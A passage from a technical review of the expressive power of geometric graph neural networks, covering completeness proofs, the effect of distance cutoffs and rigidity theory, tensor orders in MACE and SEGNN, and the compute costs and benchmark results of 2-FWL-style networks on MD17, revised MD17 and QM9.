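The remaining question is whether two balanced clouds can have the same directions but different colours. Suppose eight atoms lie in the directions of a cube's corners, four near the centre and four farther away. The three corners next to any given corner all form the same angle with it. The sum of all three lies on the line through that corner, but the sum of only one or two of them doesn't. In a balanced cloud, the three must therefore have the same colour. Since this holds at every corner, the near atoms form one tetrahedron and the far atoms form another. A quarter turn swaps the two tetrahedra, so all balanced clouds with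 these atoms are congruent. Any other arrangement of the near and far atoms in these directions is unbalanced and has a frame.

Dym and colleagues checked by computer that the same kind of argument works for all sixteen sets from the regular solids. Their program writes every coordinate as a combination of sixteen fixed numbers with rational coefficients, so it can decide whether two values are equal without rounding. They proved the cases of the two families of rings by hand. They developed the completeness proof with the AI model Astra 6 and checked the results themselves.

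The network separates mirror images. If an application should treat them as equal, averaging the network's predictions for the cloud and its mirror image is enough. The averaged network can still approximate every continuous function that is invariant under reflections.

### An existing architecture with order-one features

The proof can also show that other networks are complete, if they can imitate these four steps. Dym and colleagues do this for a modified version of SEGNN, whose name stands for steerable graph neural network. The modified version joins every point to all points, including itself, and uses positions relative to the centre as its geometric input. Unlike the original, it doesn't treat reflections as symmetries. It has four message-passing layers:

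1. The first computes $h_i$.
2. The second computes the two vectors.
3. The third computes their lengths, dot product and cross product.
4. The fourth measures all points in the frame.

The third layer requires a small trick. SEGNN can multiply a stored vector by a position but not by another stored vector, so it can't compute $y_{i,1}\times y_{i,2}$ directly. But $y_{i,2}$ is a weighted sum of positions, so

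$$y_{i,1}\times y_{i,2}=y_{i,1}\times x_i+\sum_j\psi_2(h_i,h_j,x_i\cdot x_j)\,\big(y_{i,1}\times x_j\big).$$

Every term on the right is a product of a stored vector and a position, and the network can add these up as messages. Four layers and features of order at most 1 are therefore enough for clouds of any size, although the number of features per point may depend on the pair of clouds. The theorem doesn't cover the published SEGNN, EGNN or PaiNN. Extending it to them would require showing that they can also carry out the four steps, or finding another proof.

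### Why order 1 is enough although polynomials need degree 99

One of the two results from 2026 requires polynomials of degree at least 99 for twenty points, while the other uses features of order 1. The results are compatible because the degree bound applies only to polynomials, and most networks also compute other functions.

The two polygons from the lower bound lie in a plane, where 1-WL with distances is complete. A distance message passing network, with only order-0 features, can therefore separate them, although polynomials need degree 99 to do so. The network can do this because it applies functions such as tanh, whose power series has terms of arbitrarily high degree. In the two-vector network, the functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ provide the high-degree terms. The proof needs $\phi$ and $\psi$ to pick out points with a particular angle and colour, which no polynomial of low degree can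 do in general.

Tensor Field Networks and MACE also apply learned functions to distances, and these need not be polynomials. Hordan and colleagues therefore don't claim that the lower bound of $n^2/4-1$ applies to the order of these networks. They leave open whether either network is complete with an order that doesn't depend on $n$ when all points exchange messages. The result for SEGNN suggests that a fixed order may be enough, but it doesn't prove this for Tensor Field Networks or MACE, because these networks apply nonlinear functions in fewer places. Hordan and colleagues do prove that MACE with a cutoff needs higher orders for larger neighbourhoods if its depth and the number of features it multiplies are fixed.

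### Separation in practice

Dym and colleagues tested the two-vector network on the 21 pairs of clouds that distance message passing can't separate. With randomly drawn parameters, it separated every pair in all 100 draws. They then trained it to classify the two clouds of each pair, using ten random starts per pair and different widths (the number of units in its hidden layers).

| Width | Runs that classified both clouds correctly (of 210) |
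|---|---|
| 4 | 129 |
| 8 | 203 |
| 16 | 205 |
| 32 | 210 |
| 64 | 209 |

At width 4, the network with random parameters also separated every pair, but training failed in more than a third of the runs. The outputs for two clouds can differ by too little for training to amplify the difference. At width 32, the two-vector network was as reliable as GeoNGNN, though it generally needed more training steps. These tests show that training can find suitable parameters for small, highly symmetric clouds. Dym and colleagues haven't yet tested the network on real data such as molecular energies, so it is unknown whether it predicts as well as larger models.

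### Do symmetric clouds need higher orders?

Cen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are High-Degree Representations Really Unnecessary in Equivariant Graph Neural Networks?*, argue that vectors are not enough for symmetric inputs. Let $f(X)$ be a vector that a network outputs for the whole cloud, and let $R$ be a rotation that carries the cloud to itself. The output must rotate with the cloud, but the cloud hasn't changed, so

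$$f(X)=f(RX)=R\,f(X).$$

The output of an equivariant network must stay the same under every symmetry of the point cloud. The zero vector is the only vector that every symmetry of a cube leaves unchanged, so every such network with a vector output gives zero for a cube. The same argument applies to higher-order outputs, and Cen and colleagues worked out in which cases it forces them to be zero.

| Shape | Orders at which the output must be zero | Lowest order above 0 that can be nonzero |
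|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| Cube, octahedron | 2 and all odd orders | 4 |
| Dodecahedron, icosahedron | 2, 4, 8, 14 and all odd orders | 6 |

They tested this by training networks to tell each of the five solids from a rotated copy of itself. EGNN and another network with only vectors scored 50%, which is chance, on every solid. Tensor Field Networks, MACE and their own network, HEGNN, scored 100% on every solid when they used all orders up to 6, but 50% with orders up to 2.

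The mathematics is correct, but the test doesn't measure completeness. A solid and its rotated copy are congruent, so any invariant network, including a complete one, must give them the same output and fail the test. Dym and colleagues reply that the result matters for tasks that have to recover the input's orientation. It doesn't affect invariant predictions such as energies. The two-vector network turns each point's vectors into invariant numbers and sums only those numbers across points, and they don't cancel.

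For some equivariant predictions, zero is also the right answer. The dipole moment, for example, is a vector, and it is zero for a molecule with the symmetry of a cube. Higher orders are necessary when the output has a higher order, such as a description of a cube's orientation. The theorem of Dym and colleagues covers only invariant outputs. They expect it to extend to equivariant ones but haven't proved this.

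Cen and colleagues also tried tetrahedra with random displacements, since real molecules are never exactly symmetric. With displacements of about 1% to 50% of the typical distance from the centre, EGNN scored between 45% and 65%, while HEGNN with order-3 features always scored 100%. A slightly distorted tetrahedron gives a vector output close to zero, which is hard to use. This is also a test of orientation, but it shows that the difficulty extends to roughly symmetric clouds.

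Their simulations of charged particles are better evidence that higher orders help in practice. The networks predicted where the particles would be after 1,000 time steps, and the table gives the mean squared error multiplied by 100.

| Network | 5 particles | 100 particles |
|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 0.65 | 1.36 |
| HEGNN, orders up to 1 | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| HEGNN, orders up to 2 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| HEGNN, orders up to 3 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
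| HEGNN, orders up to 6 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

With 100 particles, every increase in order reduced the error, and order 6 took 1.9 times as long as EGNN. With 5 particles, order 6 did worse than EGNN. Expressive power alone can't explain this pattern, because a network with orders up to 6 can represent everything that its lower-order versions can. The networks were trained on 5,000 examples. When there are many particles, higher orders may make the right function easier to learn from that much data, even if vectors would be enough to represent it.

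## What happens when the graph leaves out distant pairs?

When a graph leaves out distant pairs, the remaining distances may not determine the shape of the point cloud. The completeness theorems for 2-FWL, subgraph networks and DimeNet assume that the graph joins every pair of points, but most models for large molecules use a cutoff.

Leaving out distant pairs reduces computation. In a protein with 5,000 atoms and all pairs joined, one round of distance message passing sends about 25 million messages, and a layer of GeoNGNN or DimeNet handles 125 billion entries. If each atom has only 30 neighbours, these numbers fall to 150,000 and 4.5 million. Li and colleagues calculate that the computation in a GeoNGNN layer grows as $n^3$ with all pairs joined, but only in proportion to $n$ if the cutoff, the size of the marked copies and the width of the network are fixed.

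### Two triangles on a hinge

Two equilateral triangles $PQX$ and $PQY$ with side 1 share the edge $PQ$, like the covers of a book joined at the spine. When the book is open flat, $X$ and $Y$ are $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ apart. When it is open at a right angle, they are $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$ apart. The other five distances are all 1, so a cutoff of 1.1 leaves out only the pair $X$, $Y$ in both cases.

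The two clouds therefore have the same graph with the same edge labels. Distance message passing cannot tell them apart, and neither can 2-FWL or $k$-FWL for any larger $k$ if it only gets distances below the cutoff. The same is true of two rigid pieces of any size that share only two points, as long as no distance between points crosses the cutoff while the hinge moves.

Angles do help here. $X$ and $Y$ are both neighbours of $P$, and the angle between them at $P$ is 120° in the flat shape and about 75.5° in the folded one. With a cutoff, an angle can supply a distance that the graph leaves out, but it is redundant when all pairs are joined because the network already has that distance.

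### The geometric Weisfeiler-Leman test

Joshi and colleagues designed a test for this setting, the geometric Weisfeiler-Leman test (GWL). Each point $i$ has a colour $c_i$ and a geometric object $g_i$, which at the start contains only the colour and any vector attached to the point, such as a velocity. In each round, the point collects the objects of its neighbours together with the vectors to them:

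$$g_i^{\text{new}}=\big(c_i,\,g_i,\ \{\!\{(c_j,\,g_j,\,x_i-x_j) : j\text{ is a neighbour of }i\}\!\}\big),\qquad c_i^{\text{new}}=\text{I-HASH}\big(g_i^{\text{new}}\big).$$

I-HASH gives two objects the same colour exactly when a single rotation, possibly with a reflection, applied to all the vectors in one object turns it into the other.

Invariant GWL uses the same I-HASH but passes on only colours:

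$$c_i^{\text{new}}=\text{I-HASH}\big(c_i,\ \{\!\{(c_j,\,x_i-x_j) : j\text{ is a neighbour of }i\}\!\}\big).$$

In this test, a point's label records the exact shape of its own neighbourhood, but not how its neighbours' neighbourhoods are oriented relative to it. Joshi and colleagues prove that networks that pass equivariant features are at most as powerful as GWL at telling geometric graphs apart, and that networks that pass only invariant features are at most as powerful as invariant GWL. Networks reach these limits if their aggregation, update and pooling steps lose no information except the orientation that symmetry requires them to ignore.

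An example from the paper shows the difference. Its points, in suitable coordinates, form a chain:

$$(-2,1,1),\quad(-1,0,0),\quad(0,0,0),\quad(1,0,0),\quad(2,-1,\mp1).$$

The last point is at height $-1$ in the first cloud and $+1$ in the second, so the clouds differ by a quarter turn of one end about the axis of the chain. With a cutoff of 1.8, each point's only neighbours are the points next to it in the chain. Every neighbourhood has the same shape in both clouds, so invariant GWL cannot separate them, however many rounds it runs.

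GWL separates them in two rounds. By then the middle point has received two vectors, one from each of its neighbours to the end of the chain on that side. Their dot product, which rotation cannot change, is $-3$ in the first cloud and $-1$ in the second.

Invariant networks therefore cannot compute several global properties. The middle point is at the centre of the first cloud but 0.4 away from the centre of the second, so with a cutoff these networks can't generally find a point's distance from the centre. The completeness proofs for 2-FWL and GeoNGNN start from that distance. Joshi and colleagues also list dihedral angles and the volume of the box around the cloud as properties these networks can't compute.

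### How much of this power does the test assume?

If the cutoff graph is connected and no points coincide, GWL distinguishes all clouds after as many rounds as the largest number of steps between two points. By then, each point's object contains the position of every other point relative to it, so the object's colour determines the whole cloud up to rotation and reflection.

Joshi and colleagues state a sharper result, that $k$ rounds are enough if the clouds differ within $k$ steps of some point under every matching of their graphs. This isn't quite right, because the test compares only the collections of colours. For example, two zigzag chains of six points can have equal steps but bends of 90°, 90°, 120°, 120° in one and 90°, 120°, 90°, 120° in the other. No matching of the graphs makes all the one-step neighbourhoods agree, but after one round each colour appears equally often in both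 chains, and it takes a second round to separate them.

When the graph joins every pair, the neighbourhood of a point is the whole cloud. One round of either test is then complete, but only because I-HASH already decides whether two clouds are congruent, which is the problem the test is meant to solve. GWL therefore can't explain why 2-FWL is complete and distance message passing is not. It measures the information a network loses because the graph leaves out pairs, assuming the network loses none within a neighbourhood.

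To study the information lost within a neighbourhood, Joshi and colleagues restrict I-HASH to quantities that involve at most $k$ points, including the central one. The number of points a quantity involves is its body order, so distances to the centre have body order 2 and angles at the centre have body order 3. They test single layers on pairs of neighbourhoods that agree in all quantities up to a given body order. Most of these pairs come from earlier work by Pozdnyakov and others.

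| Layer | Pair agrees up to order 2 | Pair agrees up to order 3 | Pair agrees up to order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet (order 2) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| DimeNet (order 3) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| SphereNet (order 4) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| MACE (order 5) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These results apply to only one layer, so they don't conflict with the proof that several DimeNet layers are complete when all pairs are joined. With a cutoff, however, a network can't always make up for weak layers by adding more.

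### Chains that test depth

GWL also assumes that information travels any distance without loss. Joshi and colleagues tested this assumption by training real networks on pairs of $k$-chains. A $k$-chain has $k$ points on a straight line and one more point at each end, off the line. The end points are on the same side of the line in one chain of the pair and on opposite sides in the other.

GWL can distinguish the chains only after information from both ends has reached the same point, which takes $\lfloor k/2\rfloor+1$ rounds. For $k=4$, each chain has six points, and the third is two steps from one end and three from the other, so three rounds are enough.

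Networks with only invariant features failed on these chains at any depth, as predicted, unless they received all distances or a global property as input. The equivariant networks often needed more layers than the test does, and for chains longer than $k=4$ all of them tended to. The problem was worst for EGNN, which has a single vector per point to carry everything that point has received. Joshi and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence of oversquashing, the loss of information when a network compresses messages from many points into features of fixed size.

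Sverdlov and Dym (2024), in *On the Expressive Power of Sparse Geometric MPNNs*, repeated the experiment with EGenNet, a network similar to EGNN that keeps many vectors per point. For $k=4$, it succeeded in all ten trials with three layers, the minimum. For $k=12$, where the minimum is seven, they tried 7 to 11 layers with ten runs each, and only EGenNet succeeded with seven. Keeping more vectors therefore seems to reduce the loss, at least on this artificial task.

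### Which graphs fix the shape?

The hinge and the chains lead to the general question of which graphs have edge lengths that determine the whole cloud, which is a classical subject called rigidity theory. A graph with given positions is globally rigid if every placement of its points with the same edge lengths is congruent to the original. A graph is generically globally rigid if this holds for all generic positions, meaning positions whose coordinates satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Randomly chosen positions are generic with probability one.

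The graph that joins all pairs is globally rigid, but much sparser graphs can be too. One such graph starts with four points in space, all joined, and adds further points one at a time, each joined to four earlier ones that don't lie in one plane. The distances to those four points determine the new point's position. For 100 points, this takes 390 edges instead of 4,950. A cutoff graph is globally rigid if it contains all the edges of a graph built this way on its points, which is easier to achieve in a compact cluster than in a long chain.

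The hinge can move, so it isn't globally rigid. A graph that can't move may also fail to be globally rigid. An example is a triangle with one point above it and one below, each joined to all three corners but not to each other. The edge lengths prevent small changes of shape, but reflecting the upper point in the plane of the triangle moves it below the triangle and keeps every edge length the same.

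For five or more points in space, a necessary condition is that the graph stays connected after removing any three points. The last example fails it, since removing the triangle's three points leaves two unconnected points. Two larger pieces joined by a hinge also fail, since removing only the two hinge points disconnects them.

### Invariant networks need rigidity

Sverdlov and Dym prove that distance message passing identifies every generic cloud on a given graph if and only if the graph is generically globally rigid, in which case one round is enough.

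The proof for rigid graphs relies on the fact that no two pairs of points in a generic cloud are at the same distance. After one round, each point has the list of its edge lengths, and each length appears in exactly two lists, those of the edge's two ends. The lists therefore determine which points the graph joins. Because the graph is rigid, its edge lengths then determine the cloud's shape. The other direction uses a 2010 theorem of Gortler, Healy and Thurston. If a graph isn't generically globally rigid, every generic cloud on it has a non-congruent partner with the same edge lengths, so the network gives both the same output.

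The second half assumes that the graph is given separately from the positions, as with a list of chemical bonds. With a cutoff, moving the points can change the graph. In the triangle example, suppose the sides have length 1 and the two other points are at distances 1 and 1.1 from all three corners. These points are about 1.75 apart when they are on opposite sides of the triangle, but only about 0.12 apart after the reflection. A cutoff of 1.2 therefore adds an edge between them after the reflection, and message passing can tell the clouds apart. A missing edge also gives information, because it shows that a distance exceeds the cutoff. In the hinge, however, this information is the same for both shapes.

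"Invariant" has a narrower meaning here than in the work of Joshi and colleagues. The networks in the theorem collect one distance per neighbour. Invariant GWL uses the exact shape of a neighbourhood, including the distances between neighbours, so it has the distances between all points up to two steps apart. DimeNet gets the same distances from its angles.

Sverdlov and Dym tested this on two pairs of chains in the plane with identical edge lengths. The chains in pair a differ in the distance between points two steps apart, while those in pair b differ only at three steps. The table shows the accuracy when the graph also joins points up to two or three steps apart.

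| Network | Pair | Original chain | Up to two steps | Up to three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet | a | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| DimeNet and SphereNet | a | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SchNet | b | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| DimeNet and SphereNet | b | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| EGenNet | a and b | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In every case where DimeNet succeeds and SchNet fails, SchNet also succeeds once the graph joins points one step further apart. Adding longer edges is a general remedy. In the plane, joining all points up to three steps apart makes any connected graph generically globally rigid, and in space, joining those up to four steps apart does the same.

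### Equivariant networks need only a connected graph

For networks that pass vectors or other equivariant features, Sverdlov and Dym prove that generic point clouds on a graph are identifiable if and only if the graph is connected. In three dimensions, four rounds of message passing are enough for a cloud of any size. They assume that each layer is injective up to the symmetries it must respect.

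If the graph is disconnected, the network can't detect one part turning or moving on its own, because no messages pass between the parts and the invariant numbers it finally computes at each point don't change when that point's part turns or moves. If the graph is connected, four rounds give each point its distances to all points up to four steps away. The network can therefore imitate one round of distance message passing on the graph that joins every pair of points at most four steps apart, which is generically globally rigid. In a chain, for example, this graph joins each point to the four before it, which is the construction with 390 edges. In a September 2026 thesis, Sverdlov describes the two theorems as, to the author's knowledge, the first generic characterization of expressive power on sparse geometric graphs.

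The bound of four rounds for any size doesn't apply to the 12-chain, which needs seven, because twelve of its points lie on one line and so it isn't generic. If we shift these points slightly at random, the theorem applies and four rounds are enough in principle. But if the shifts are about a thousandth of the spacing, turning one end of the chain changes the distances within four steps by only about a millionth, which would hardly affect a real network's output. For nearly straight chains, the number of steps between the ends is a better guide than the theorem to the depth a network needs.

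A layer that is injective for all clouds is probably expensive, since it would make the network complete when all pairs are joined. Sverdlov and Dym ask for less and show that EGenNet is as powerful as such a network on generic clouds. Each point has $C$ vectors, and the update for vector number $q$ is

$$v_{i,q}^{\text{new}}=\sum_{j\text{ neighbour of }i}\Big(\phi_{q,0}\,(x_i-x_j)+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\phi_{q,c}\,v_{j,c}\Big).$$

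Small neural networks compute the weights $\phi$ from the distance between $i$ and $j$ and the lengths of $j$'s vectors. For clouds of up to $N$ points in space, $C=6N+1$ vectors are enough for almost every choice of parameters.

The theorem doesn't cover symmetric molecules, and Sverdlov and Dym say that the network may struggle with them. In the three chemical datasets they used, few points in a molecule are equally far from its centre, so most of these molecules are close to generic. They also tested EGenNet on confused pairs from Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, which are not generic. It separated them, but no theorem guarantees this.

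### How high must the order be within a cutoff?

Networks with higher tensor orders have degree bounds that grow with the number of points in the whole cloud. In their October 2026 paper, Hordan and colleagues show that with a cutoff $\rho$, the order can depend on the number of points in a neighbourhood instead. The clouds must satisfy these conditions:

- All points are distinct, and no ball of radius $\rho$ contains more than $K$ of them.
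- Call two points linked if they are within $\rho$ of each other and their neighbourhoods share four points that don't lie in one plane. These links connect the whole cloud.
- No two different ordered choices of four points are congruent.

For such clouds, one layer of their modified MACE is complete if it uses order $\lfloor D/2\rfloor$, where $D=18K^2-18K+9$, and products of up to $K-1$ features. With $K=20$, the order is 3,424 whether the cloud has 20 points or 10,000. The bound for whole clouds would give an order of about 900 million for 10,000 points.

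The proof reconstructs the cloud from its neighbourhoods. One layer of this order determines the shape of each neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods of two linked points share four points, which the network can identify in both because no other four have the same shape. Those four points fix how the two neighbourhoods fit together, and since the links connect the whole cloud, its shape is determined too. If the neighbourhoods shared only two points, they could still rotate relative to each other, like the two triangles on the hinge.

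Even one perfectly symmetric methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) violates the last condition, because listing the hydrogens in a different order gives four points congruent to the first four. So this is again a theorem about clouds without exact symmetries.

Hordan and colleagues also give point clouds that MACE cannot separate if its order is too low. Each cloud has one point at the origin and two regular rings of $p$ and $q$ points around a common axis, so it has $K=p+q+1$ points. Turning one ring relative to the other changes the shape, but the only distances that change are between the rings, and these are all above the cutoff. The centre point is a neighbour of both rings, so the angles there still contain the information about how the rings are turned.

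MACE may still miss it, because a feature of order $\ell$ goes through at most $\ell$ oscillations when a ring makes a full turn, and multiplying features adds up their oscillations. For a ring with many points, slow oscillations cancel in the sum over the ring. Let $\ell$ be the highest order, $\nu$ the number of features that a layer multiplies and $T$ the number of layers. With the standard pooling step, separating all such clouds requires

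$$\ell\,(\nu+\nu^2+\dots+\nu^T)\ \geq\ 2\left\lfloor\frac{K-1}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

For $\ell=\nu=3$, values that Hordan and colleagues consider typical of practice, the limits are as follows.

| Layers | Left-hand side | MACE fails on some of these clouds from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | $K=11$ |
| 2 | 36 | $K=39$ |
| 3 | 117 | $K=119$ |

Each extra layer roughly triples the left-hand side, so depth helps a great deal. But with fixed depth and fixed $\nu$, the order must grow at least in proportion to the size of the neighbourhood. The ring clouds satisfy the first two conditions of the completeness theorem but fail the third because the rings are symmetric, so the two results don't give upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. Hordan and colleagues leave open whether an order proportional to $K$ would be enough.

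### 2-FWL, DimeNet and subgraph networks with a cutoff

The completeness proofs for these three need all the distances, and the hinge shows that 2-FWL is incomplete if it gets only those below the cutoff. DimeNet separates the two positions of the hinge by its angles, but it can't separate the five-point chains with a quarter turn. 2-FWL can imitate DimeNet when all pairs are joined, but the usual ranking no longer holds with a cutoff, because DimeNet can then use distances between two neighbours of a point that 2-FWL never receives.

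On generic point clouds, 2-FWL has no advantage over simple message passing if both get the same distances below a cutoff. If these distances determine the cloud's shape, one round of message passing already identifies it. Otherwise, a stronger test can't recover the shape, except by using the fact that unconnected points are farther apart than the cutoff. The extra power of 2-FWL can matter only for clouds with special positions, such as symmetric ones.

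Li and colleagues describe a pair of clouds that distance message passing cannot tell apart even with all distances. GeoNGNN separates them when each marked copy contains only the nearest neighbours. The two six-point clouds from the icosahedron show the same effect. With a cutoff of 2.5, each point has two neighbours at distance 2 in both clouds, so message passing gives every point the same colour. In the copy that marks $u$ and contains only points within the cutoff, the two neighbours of $u$ are joined in cloud A but not in cloud B, where they are 3.236 apart. One inner layer is enough to detect this difference.

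The same cutoff also keeps GeoNGNN from detecting other changes. Cloud A now consists of two separate triangles. Turning one of them five degrees about their common axis changes the cloud's shape but brings no new pair within the cutoff, so the network gives the same output before and after the turn.

Li and colleagues call the expressive power of these invariant models on general sparse graphs an open question. Sverdlov and Dym likewise leave 2-FWL on sparse graphs to future work, as a possible way to handle symmetric inputs efficiently. They add that 2-FWL can't distinguish all inputs when the graph doesn't depend on the positions, because if all points are in the same place, only the graph is left, and 2-FWL can't distinguish all graphs. A cutoff rules out this case because the positions then determine the edges. For cutoff graphs, it is still open whether 2-FWL identifies every symmetric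 cloud whose short distances fix its shape.

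## What does 2-FWL power cost, and does it improve predictions?

When a network joins all pairs of $n$ points, a 2-FWL layer takes about $n$ times as much time and memory as a layer of distance message passing. This is practical for small molecules, and the 2-FWL network 2-F-DisGNN has some of the lowest errors on the standard benchmarks. Completeness doesn't seem to explain these low errors, since some networks with similar guarantees have much larger errors and some without a guarantee do about as well.

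### The cost of one layer

Distance message passing stores one feature per point and sends $n^2$ messages per layer. A 2-FWL network stores one feature per ordered pair of points, and each of these $n^2$ features collects an entry from every point, for $n^3$ entries in total. GeoNGNN and DimeNet also process $n^3$ entries when they connect every pair of points.

These counts treat the width of a feature (how many numbers it contains) as fixed, but the completeness proofs rely on injective sums, which require a width proportional to $n$. Li and colleagues (2024) count the operations this takes in GeoNGNN. A one-layer network with about $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs needs about $n^2$ multiplications, and it runs on $n$ entries for each of the $n^2$ pairs, which gives about $n^5$ multiplications in total.

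| One layer, all pairs joined | Growth | 20 atoms | 2,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance message passing, fixed width | $n^2$ | 400 | 4 million |
| 2-F-DisGNN or GeoNGNN, fixed width | $n^3$ | 8,000 | 8 billion |
| GeoNGNN, width that guarantees injective sums | $n^5$ | 3.2 million | $3.2\times10^{16}$ |

The figures leave out constant factors. At ten trillion operations per second, the last entry would take about 53 minutes to run one layer on one molecule.

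Reordering the calculation reduces the number of steps from $n^5$ to $n^4$. The one-layer network computes $\sigma(Ax+b)$ for each entry $x=(h_{ik},d_{kj})$, and $Ax$ splits into a part that depends on $h_{ik}$ and a part that depends on $d_{kj}$. The first part takes $n^2$ multiplications but is the same for every $j$, so the network can compute it once per pair $(i,k)$. Adding the second part takes about $n$ steps for each of the $n^3$ entries. Each part then takes about $n^4$ steps in total, or $1.6\times10^{13}$ for 2,000 atoms.

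The 2-FWL network that Hordan and colleagues analysed in 2024 also takes on the order of $n^4$ operations at the guaranteed width of $6n+1$, since it multiplies that many pairs of $n\times n$ matrices. Their paper gives the operation count for a single matrix multiplication because it assumes that the data have few degrees of freedom, so a small width is enough. Using Strassen's algorithm lowers the exponent of each multiplication from 3 to about 2.81.

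2-F-DisGNN already uses 512 numbers per pair, which exceeds the guaranteed width of $6n+1$ for molecules of up to 85 atoms. For 2,000 atoms, the guaranteed width is 12,001.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A feature of 512 numbers takes about 2 kilobytes at 4 bytes per number. For a molecule of 2,000 atoms, one layer of point features takes 4 megabytes, while one layer of pair features takes 8.2 gigabytes, or 192 gigabytes at the guaranteed width. Training has to store the features of every layer, and 2-F-DisGNN has four to six layers, so one such molecule would need at least 33 to 49 gigabytes, even with 512 numbers per pair.

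### Measured time and memory

Li and colleagues (2023) timed 2-F-DisGNN on molecules with 9 to 21 atoms, in batches of 32. Their table also includes TorchMD-Net, an equivariant network that stores features for single atoms.

| Average over eight molecules | 2-F-DisGNN | DimeNet | TorchMD-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a training step | 124 ms | 196 ms | 108 ms |
| Time for a prediction | 34 ms | 53 ms | 39 ms |
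| Memory for a prediction | 1.5 GB | 2.8 GB | 1.2 GB |

At this size the pair network is about as fast as the atom-based one, because graphics processors multiply matrices efficiently. But from ethanol (9 atoms) to aspirin (21 atoms), 2-F-DisGNN's training time rose from 61 to 234 ms, while TorchMD-Net's stayed at about 100 ms.

Li and colleagues (2024) repeat the comparison on MD22, a dataset of molecules with 42 to 370 atoms. The table gives memory use for batches of 16 molecules.

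| Molecule | Atoms | 2-F-DisGNN | MACE | GeoNGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac-Ala3-NHMe, a small peptide | 42 | 20.5 GB | 13.4 GB | 13.0 GB |
| AT-AT, two DNA base pairs | 60 | 41.1 GB | 17.3 GB | 15.9 GB |
| Stachyose, a sugar | 87 | out of memory | 33.1 GB | 32.4 GB |

2-F-DisGNN uses twice as much memory for 60 atoms as for 42, consistent with $n^2$ growth in the number of atoms $n$. At that rate, stachyose would need 88 GB, more than the processor's 80 GB. 2-F-DisGNN also took three times as long as GeoNGNN on AT-AT.

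To save memory on MD22, GeoNGNN uses a cutoff of 7 Å, limits each marked copy to 25 atoms, and has three inner layers instead of five. These settings do not meet the conditions of its completeness theorem, so Li and colleagues' proof does not cover the version that scales to larger molecules.

### MD17 and QM9

MD17 contains snapshots from simulations of small organic molecules such as aspirin, benzene and ethanol. For each molecule, a separate model learns from 1,000 snapshots to predict the energy and the force on every atom. These networks compute forces as the rate at which their predicted energy falls as an atom moves, so accurate forces require an energy function with the right slope.

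2-F-DisGNN had lower errors than DimeNet on all 16 targets (energy and force for eight molecules). Li and colleagues report average reductions of 70% for forces and 18% for energies. For aspirin, the force error fell from 0.499 to 0.139 kcal/mol per Å, and for ethanol from 0.230 to 0.048. (One kcal/mol is about 0.043 eV.)

The gain on energies is small because Li and colleagues gave force errors a weight of 0.999 in training, which favours forces, and because the energies in MD17 contain noise that no model can remove. TorchMD-Net, which gave forces a weight of 0.8, had the best energies but worse forces.

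Storing triples instead of pairs didn't help further. 3-E-DisGNN, which stores triples, did better than GemNet on six of eight force targets, but it had higher average force errors than 2-F-DisGNN, which was also much faster.

QM9 tests something different. It contains about 134,000 different molecules, each in one stable shape, and a model has to predict properties of molecules that it never saw in training. Li and colleagues trained on 110,000 of them. 2-F-DisGNN did better than DimeNet on 11 of 12 properties, by 18.8% on average over all 12. (The main text of the paper gives 14.27%, but its table of errors yields 18.8%.)

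Most of 2-F-DisGNN's average gain over DimeNet comes from two properties. Its errors were 65% lower for the dipole moment and 91% lower for the spatial extent of the electrons, but only 7% lower on average for the other ten. TorchMD-Net and GNN-LF, which describes atoms in local frames, had larger average gains over DimeNet.

More expressive networks don't always have lower errors on QM9. SchNet, which is incomplete, predicted the spatial extent with an error of 0.073, compared with 0.331 for DimeNet. Cormorant, a network with equivariant tensors, had a larger average error than SchNet over the twelve properties.

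WeLNet, the 2-FWL network of Hordan and colleagues, has mixed results on other tasks. In simulations of charged particles with gravity added, its squared error was 0.0054, compared with 0.0073 for the next best model. With a magnetic-like force instead of gravity, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.0238 and 0.0240. The three-dimensional shapes WeLNet generated for QM9 molecules were closer to the reference shapes than those of the best earlier model, UniMol (0.161 Å compared with 0.191 Å), but they covered fewer of the reference shapes (92.7% compared with 97.0%).

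### Revised MD17

Revised MD17 is a version of MD17 that has more accurate energies and covers ten molecules. Models train on 950 snapshots and use 50 more for validation. The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues compares eight models on it. Each model's average rank covers every energy and force target for which it has a result, and a lower rank is better. The force errors are in kcal/mol per Å.

| Model | Proved complete? | Average rank | Aspirin | Ethanol | Benzene |
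|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-F-DisGNN | yes | 2.25 | 0.152 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| MACE | not at the orders in use | 2.50 | 0.152 | 0.048 | 0.007 |
| GeoNGNN | yes | 2.55 | 0.172 | 0.048 | 0.007 |
| NequIP | not at the orders in use | 2.80 | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.007 |
| GemNet | with end points and no cutoff | 5.00 | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| DimeNet | with end points and no cutoff | 5.70 | 0.355 | 0.186 | 0.017 |
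| Distance message passing | no, it is incomplete | 6.55 | 0.486 | 0.077 | 0.221 |
| PaiNN | no proof | 6.71 | 0.371 | 0.231 | – |

The results for most of the other models come from earlier papers, and the amount of tuning varied between papers. Li and colleagues trained DimeNet themselves with its default settings.

The comparison between GeoNGNN and distance message passing is better controlled. GeoNGNN is distance message passing on marked copies, and Li and colleagues gave both networks seven layers in total and a width of 512. Plain distance message passing had errors 8.6 times as large as GeoNGNN's on average. This average depends heavily on a few targets, such as the forces in benzene, where the ratio was 34. The median ratio was 4.4, and both ratios for ethanol were about 1.6.

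Revised MD17 is one of the few benchmarks where GeoNGNN meets the conditions of its theorem. It had five inner layers there, and the 13 Å cutoff included the whole molecule.

### Completeness doesn't explain the gap

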